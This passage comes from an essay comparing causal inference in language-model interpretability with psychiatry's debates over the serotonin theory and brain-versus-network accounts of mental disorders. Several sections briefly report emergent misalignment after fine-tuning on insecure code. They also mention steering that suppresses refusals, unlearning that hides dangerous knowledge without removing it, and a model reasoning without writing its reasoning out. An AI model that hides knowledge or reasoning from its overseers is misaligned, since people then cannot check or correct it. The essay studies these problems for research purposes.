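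They also compared wording with evidence in 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of cases, a reader could take the wording to claim more than the method can show, as when a paper says that a model "encodes" something but shows only that a classifier can read it off. Excluding phrases that may be mere convention lowers the figure to 47%. The figures are rough because language models did the rating and agreed only moderately. The figures measure how papers phrase their findings, not whether the findings are correct.

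The top rung, counterfactuals, may be easier to reach in a language model than in medicine. A doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but researchers can change any number in a network and repeat the run exactly (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*). They can learn what the model would have written if certain activations had been different by setting those activations and rerunning it. It is much harder to learn whether the model would have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful, because that requires knowing which activations amount to recognizing harm. Intervening on activations can't settle this if several answers fit the results.

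### Many explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed how many explanations can fit the same behavior. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function of two inputs, A and B, that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to work out "A or B" and "A and B", then check that the first is true and the second is false. Another is to work out "A without B" and "B without A", then check whether either is true. Both methods always give the same outputs, but their intermediate steps differ, so a network that uses one is not using the other.

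The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then searched for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps that fit the neurons' activations, and found an average of about 536 per circuit.

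They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could carry out the steps of each. They tested each match by intervention. If a neuron was meant to hold the value of "A or B", for example, they copied its activation from a run on one input into a run on another and checked that the output changed exactly as it would under the algorithm. Across the two algorithms, 159 ways of matching steps to neurons passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm. The intervention therefore couldn't show which algorithm the network was using, or which neurons carried it out.

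Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, though the benefit leveled off after four functions. This gives some hope for language models, which have to do far more than compute a function of two inputs. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few small layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. They accept that language models may be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should explain why.

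Having several explanations is harmless if we only want to predict or control the network and they all work equally well. It is a problem when they predict different results for an experiment that nobody has run. For example, a circuit that leaves out a neuron suggests that the neuron doesn't matter, which we can test by removing that neuron from the full network. Méloux and colleagues propose stricter standards of this kind that also require an explanation to justify what it leaves out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the steps of an explanation to match the model's activations layer by layer, not only its outputs. Such standards would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits, but nobody has shown that they would leave only one.

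### Inferring a cause from a drug that works

Psychiatrists have argued for decades about a similar inference. According to *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, the idea that depression comes from a shortage of monoamines (a group of brain chemicals that includes serotonin and noradrenaline) arose in the 1950s from the effects of drugs. Reserpine, which depletes monoamines, seemed to make patients depressed, while the first antidepressants, which increase the action of monoamines, made patients better. The evidence came from interventions in both directions, but these drugs act on several chemicals at once, and reserpine depletes noradrenaline in particular.

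A treatment can work without reversing the cause of an illness. Aspirin, for example, relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. SSRIs, antidepressants such as paroxetine that act mainly on serotonin, drew attention to serotonin's possible role in depression. *The self on its axis* describes patients' improvement on such drugs as "perhaps the best evidence" that serotonin is involved, but improvement alone doesn't show that a lack of serotonin causes depression.

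In *The serotonin theory of depression*, Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues (2022) mention two other explanations for the effects of antidepressants. The drugs may dull emotions in general, or they may strengthen the placebo effect, for example because patients notice side effects and realize they are taking a real drug. Two other findings fit poorly with a simple serotonin shortage. According to *From Serotonin to Neuroplasticity*, SSRIs raise serotonin between nerve cells quickly, but patients improve only later. And according to *Serotonin and Depression*, large doses of tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin, greatly increased serotonin in the brain without relieving depression. Raising serotonin this way should also have helped if low serotonin were the whole problem.

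Moncrieff and colleagues set the drug trials aside and looked for more direct evidence of low serotonin. They drew on 17 studies, most of them reviews of earlier research, in six areas:

| Area | What they found |
|---|---|
| Serotonin and its breakdown product in blood and spinal fluid | No link with depression once they took antidepressant use into account |
| Serotonin receptors | Weak signs of more serotonin activity, not less |
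| The protein that removes serotonin from between nerve cells | Weak signs of more serotonin activity, not less |
| Lowering serotonin with a drink that lacks tryptophan | No effect on mood in most healthy volunteers, and a small effect in 75 people with a family history of depression |
| The gene for the protein that removes serotonin | No link in the largest study, of 115,257 people |
| The same gene combined with stress | No link in the two largest and best studies |

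They found no convincing evidence that low serotonin causes depression. Many of the patients in the receptor and protein studies had taken antidepressants, which may have affected the results.

Jauhar, Arnone and colleagues (2023), in *A leaky umbrella has little value*, replied that the review mixed different types of study, judged them by its own criteria, and misread some of the findings. *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?* also objects that the review doesn't make clear why it included some individual studies and left out others.

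The dispute over the tryptophan experiments matters most to the causal question because these experiments change serotonin and then measure mood. Moncrieff and colleagues wrote that the drink lowered mood slightly more than a sham drink in people diagnosed with depression. Jauhar and colleagues point to a much larger effect in the same data. Among people who had recovered from depression and were not taking antidepressants, mood fell by 1.9 standard deviations, or by 1.06 without one outlying study. The experiments were small, and several came from one research group. The drink may also alter other brain chemistry, so even this effect might not be due to serotonin.

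If the effect is real, serotonin affects mood in people who have been depressed, but that wouldn't show that low serotonin made them ill. The two sides could both be right, because they are partly defending different claims. Moncrieff and colleagues reject the idea that a serotonin shortage causes depression, while Jauhar and colleagues maintain that the serotonin system plays some role.

Jauhar and colleagues argue that the proven benefit of SSRIs makes their position more credible. This is a reasonable but weak argument that serotonin plays some role, since dulled emotions or a stronger placebo effect could also explain the benefit. It provides very little support for a serotonin shortage.

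### When an intervention explains a behavior

An intervention gives more insight into a behavior if it meets four further conditions. The first is that the explanation behind the intervention predicts the results of experiments that weren't used to find that explanation. For example, if an edit changes a fact in the way the model ordinarily stores facts, the model should use the new fact in related tasks. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't, which suggests that the edits created something narrower than ordinary knowledge.

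The intervention should also work in both directions, so that adding the supposed cause produces the behavior and removing it prevents the behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* did both by removing the persona directions during fine-tuning and adding them to a model without that fine-tuning. If the behavior persists after the removal, the result is harder to interpret, because another part of the model may have taken over from the part that normally produces the behavior.

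An intervention should affect the behavior only through the cause being tested. Otherwise it is fat-handed, like a therapy that also provides company, which could itself help the patient. For example, a model may stop refusing under strong steering because it can no longer write a coherent refusal, not because the steering removed what caused it to refuse.

Finally, the experiment should rule out rival explanations, usually by comparing conditions that differ only in the supposed cause. A steering experiment can use a random vector of the same length, and a drug trial can use a placebo with noticeable side effects. The control for emergent misalignment did this by keeping the insecure code the same but presenting it as course material.

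The four ways of changing a model usually meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Method | Predicts new cases | Works in both directions | Leaves other pathways alone | Rules out rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually, across wordings and languages | Usually; one can add the text or delete it | No; it changes activations throughout the model | For claims about the text, if two prompts differ in one detail |
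| Activation steering | Sometimes; the effect may weaken in new settings | Often; one can add the vector or subtract it | Only partly, and less so at high strength | Only if researchers also test other vectors |
| Weight editing | For paraphrases, but seldom for distant consequences | Seldom tested; erasing a fact is a separate experiment | Fairly well, for the facts it protects | Rarely; edits to many different layers can work |
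| Fine-tuning | Often, if the training data is varied | If researchers train another copy without the examples in question | No; it can change many weights at once | For claims about the data, if two training sets differ in one detail |

Prompting and fine-tuning are therefore best at identifying causes in the text that a model reads or learns from, and they reveal little about what happens inside it. Steering can test claims about those internal processes, but a vector that changes a behavior is not necessarily one the model uses to produce it. For example, a constant vector can produce the same trait as a prompt without acting at the same tokens.

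Suppose a model trained on false documents says that cakes bake at "450°F", and researchers want to know whether a particular direction in its activations helps produce that answer. They could find the direction using half of their questions and test it on the other half. They would have good evidence that the direction contributes to the answer if removing it brought back "350°F", adding it to the original model produced "450°F", a random direction did neither, and the answers about bread stayed the same. Even then, the direction might represent "cakes bake at 450°F" or something broader, such as "recipes use hotter ovens than people think". The researchers could distinguish these possibilities only by asking questions for which they predict different answers.

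## Is the lowest level the most explanatory?

A direction in a model's activations summarizes thousands of numbers. Someone who wants to know why the model answers "450°F" might ask for the numbers themselves, since everything the model does happens through them. Psychiatrists disagree over a similar question about the brain. Reductionists expect the best explanations of mental illness to come from the lowest level, while pluralists think that different illnesses, and different questions about the same illness, are best explained at different levels.

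### Are mental disorders brain disorders?

Thomas Insel and Bruce Cuthbert, who have both headed the US National Institute of Mental Health, took the reductionist side in their 2015 article "Brain disorders? Precisely". They expected new methods of diagnosis to redefine mental disorders as "brain circuit disorders". In *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders*, de Boer, de Bruin and colleagues (2021) treat the article as the clearest sign of how influential this view has become.

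The case for it starts from a weakness in the DSM, the standard diagnostic manual, which defines disorders by their symptoms. A diagnosis of major depression requires five symptoms from a list of nine, so two patients with the same diagnosis may share only one symptom. Similar symptoms, such as coughs, can also have different causes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Psychiatry* (2010) describes the worry that the DSM therefore groups unlike conditions together. The institute's alternative, the Research Domain Criteria, uses broad domains such as "negative valence", which includes symptoms of both anxiety and depression. Researchers can study a domain through psychology, genes or culture as well as the brain, but under this framework a diagnosis is valid only if it rests on an identifiable biological process.

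In 2008, for example, Don Ross and others proposed replacing the DSM's behavioral category of pathological gambling with one for people whose dopamine system works abnormally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought this would separate addicted gamblers from people who merely gamble too much. Their proposal also suggested that gambling addiction is more like cocaine dependence than alcoholism.

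*Brain disorders? Not really* (Borsboom, Cramer and Kalis, 2018) instead explains such disorders with a network theory, in which the symptoms cause one another and no hidden cause produces them. Insomnia, for example, can lead to fatigue, fatigue to poor concentration, and poor concentration to stress, which makes it harder to sleep. The symptoms are then parts of the disorder rather than its effects, as *Commentary: A network theory of mental disorders* (Jones, Heeren and McNally, 2017) explains.

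If this is right, there is no single brain state behind depression for neuroscientists to find. Borsboom, Cramer and Kalis add that links between symptoms often depend on what a mental state is about. Whether hearing voices leads someone to believe that the neighbors are spying on them may depend on what the voices say. The links also depend on culture and surroundings. Heavy gambling leads to debt because casinos make people stake money, and if roulette tables worked differently, the link could disappear without any change in the gamblers' brains. They conclude that neither biology nor psychology has priority, because each affects the other in feedback loops.

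An earlier study, *The Small World of Psychopathology* (Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues, 2011), gives the theory some support. Its network was built from the way symptoms overlap between disorders in the DSM. Half of the symptoms were connected, and disorders closer together in the network occurred together more often in patients. But the network reflects how the manual groups symptoms, so it doesn't show that any symptom causes another.

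*Brain disorders? Not really* drew 29 commentaries. According to one commentary's title, networks and meaning are "not enough to block reductionism". A reductionist can accept that a belief causes fear because of its content and still look for the brain processes that realize the belief. Another commentary's title is a warning against discounting models with a hidden common cause. De Boer and colleagues note that such models and network models may fit the same data equally well.

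Interventions could help decide between them, but de Boer and colleagues doubt that anyone can intervene on one symptom at a time. "Depressed mood" and "diminished pleasure" may overlap so much that any treatment for one directly affects the other. Feedback loops are another problem, because Woodward requires the intervention alone to set the value of insomnia, but the effects of insomnia also influence it.

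In 2012, Kendler looked more directly at where the known causes lie. He divided risk factors into 11 categories, from molecular genetics to culture, and reviewed the evidence for schizophrenia, major depression and alcohol dependence. The causes of each disorder were spread over many categories, so these disorders can't be sorted into hardware and software problems the way a laptop's faults can.

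This is evidence against giving one level priority in general, but some levels can still matter more than others for a particular disorder. Kendler later pointed to a 2022 study that found that the risk genes for schizophrenia were especially active in 11 of 37 tissues, and all 11 were in the brain. Some of the genetic risk for alcohol dependence, by contrast, acts through the liver. *Dualism and its place in a philosophical structure for psychiatry* quotes Kendler's recommendation of "patchy reductionism", which means explaining parts of an illness at a lower level where that works, without expecting to explain all of it that way.

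### Three approaches to explaining a language model

Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, have a similar disagreement. Those who take the bottom-up approach try to reverse-engineer a model from small components. Anthropic (2023) described the plan as breaking networks into parts that are easier to understand than the whole, then working out how the parts interact.

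The obvious parts of a language model are its neurons, which are the entries of the vector between the two matrices of a feed-forward network. Many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, hoping that the features they found this way would be easier to understand than neurons.

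The top-down approach starts with a recognizable concept, such as honesty or malice, and looks for activations that represent it, without first identifying the smaller parts that produce them. Most steering vectors come from this approach. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) presents evidence that a model can report and reason with a small set of its representations, while a much larger amount of processing runs automatically. If so, researchers could follow some of a model's reasoning without first decomposing all the processing underneath it.

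A third group judges methods by their usefulness. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability", which argued for working directly on safety problems and measuring progress on concrete tasks. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, lists this post among the critiques of the bottom-up approach and estimates that 100 to 200 people work full-time on that approach.

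Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has also shifted away from trying to decompose models completely, and toward work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. The team also studies models at several levels of abstraction. One reason for the shift is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more.

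*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the search for deep causal theories, and compares doing without them to epidemiologists saying they don't need genetics. The comparison is partly fair, since 18 months is too short a time to judge a theory that may take a decade to develop, but epidemiologists prevented a great deal of disease before they had any genetics.

### When is a high-level description faithful?

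A description of a model can be useful without matching what happens inside it. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and others developed into a method for neural networks, tests whether the description matches. A high-level variable describes a network faithfully if changing the variable has the same result as making the corresponding change in the network.

Suppose a small network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone explains it as a procedure with two steps, which first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The network has two neurons:

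h₁ = a + b + 2c,  h₂ = a + b,  output = (h₁ + h₂)/2.

The test combines two runs:

1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. The sum S is 3, the neurons are 9 and 3, and the output is 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 1. Now S is 9, the neurons are 11 and 9, and the output is 10.
3. In the explanation, return to the first run and replace S with its value from the second. The explanation predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12.
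4. Make the corresponding change in the network and check whether it also outputs 12.

It is harder to find the change to the neurons that corresponds to a change in S. The second neuron always equals S, so a classifier could read S from it perfectly. But copying its value of 9 into the first run gives (9 + 9)/2 = 9, because the first neuron still contains the old sum. Raising both neurons by 6, the difference between the two sums, gives the correct result, (15 + 9)/2 = 12. The same method works for any pair of inputs, so S is a faithful description of this network even though changing S requires changing both neurons.

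Another network sets h₁ = a and h₂ = b + c, then adds the two neurons. It gives the same answers as the first network, but the explanation is false for this network. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 1, 4, 1 both set the neurons to 1 and 5, although a + b is 3 in the first case and 5 in the second. Since the neurons don't determine a + b, nothing in them could represent S.

In general, if x is the first input and x′ the second, the network N has to satisfy

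N(x, with S taken from x′) = (a′ + b′) + c

for every pair of inputs. Large models rarely pass perfectly, so researchers report the share of pairs that match. Several explanations may also pass for the same network, as the XOR experiments showed.

A faithful high-level description loses nothing that matters to the output. Once S is 3, it makes no difference whether a and b were 1 and 2 or 0 and 3. Woodward defended coarse descriptions with a condition of the same form, conditional irrelevance. In the first network, the values of both neurons wouldn't predict the output any better than S and c do.

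### Can people understand individual neurons?

Several 2026 studies argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. The boldest is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped publish some of the original evidence against neurons. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In the first example, a car detector in an image model seemed to be hidden among dog neurons. Cammarata now calls this a misreading, because no later neuron recovers the car from that combination of dog neurons.

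Cammarata also retrained the image model with architectural changes that help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the retrained model 99% to 100% were.

For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Neurons that look polysemantic may have developed step by step. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

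The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that detects the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and people could reasonably disagree about whether this is one job or several. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against relying on any single score.

In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons can predict what the neurons do. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated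 from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Both studies concentrate on what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic look at what a neuron adds to the output. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the output, so it works like a steering vector that the context turns on. They translated these vectors into words and tested the interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

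One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so judged by its output it has one job, even though its inputs are unrelated. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron might still add different concepts on different occasions, one when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented something related to the fact.

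Understanding each neuron doesn't guarantee a short explanation of the whole model. Tigges and colleagues found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in their model raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allows the same rise in loss and measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear label, explaining one token in the largest model would take about 286,000 labels, too many for anyone to read.

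A single behavior may involve far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders do, and they used neurons to trace circuits for particular behaviors.

Some evidence counts against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, an early image model, explain less than principal components do and are harder to understand. AlexNet's age may be the reason, since Cammarata blames flaws in older architectures for much of the apparent disorder. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that it is also unknown whether the results apply to commercial models with unpublished architectures.

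Neurons have done fairly well in practical tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons work about as well as trained methods for steering models, but usually less well than trained classifiers for detecting harmful text. They also examined models after "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. Someone who looked only at the models' answers could easily have thought the knowledge was gone. This is much like Insel and Cuthbert's objection to the DSM, that similar behavior can have different causes.

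### Where the comparison with psychiatry fails

Researchers can test several interventions on identical copies of a model, which doctors can't do with a patient. Clinical trials need many patients partly because people differ from one another.

Feedback loops are also less of a problem in models. While a standard model computes one token, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so no activation can affect itself. Loops arise when the model reads text it has already written, and researchers can stop them by holding that text constant.

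Researchers can also read every weight and activation in a model, whereas a brain scan combines signals from many cells. But complete data hasn't settled which level explains a model best. Anthropic notes in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that researchers understand a network's arithmetic exactly, but not why it leads to the behavior they see. So better measurements of the brain might not settle psychiatry's dispute either.

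A model's training can be easier to trace than a person's past. Developers can keep every document they train on and retrain the model without some of them, while nobody has a complete record of a childhood or can rerun it. But people outside the company that developed a commercial model often can't see its training data.

Prompting is not much like therapy, because a prompt has to stay in the text to work, while the effect of therapy can outlast the sessions. Fine-tuning is more like therapy in this respect, but a patient can also understand the aim of the treatment, object to it and practice between sessions. Steering is not quite like a drug either, because the brain may adapt to a drug over several weeks, while a model's weights stay the same however long somebody steers it.

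These differences affect how researchers can find causes, but they don't give the lowest level priority. Every behavior of a model involves its weights and activations, just as every mental illness involves the brain, so that involvement can't explain why a model shows one behavior and not another. Experiments have changed models' behavior through the wording of a prompt, the framing of training data and directions in activations. The known causes are therefore spread across levels, as Kendler found in psychiatry.

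The argument that causes can depend on meaning applies to models too, as the experiments with insecure code show. A complete list of neurons might describe how a model trained on that code differs from one trained on the same code presented as course material. But to predict which training set will cause trouble, a developer has to consider what the text implies about the person who wrote the code.
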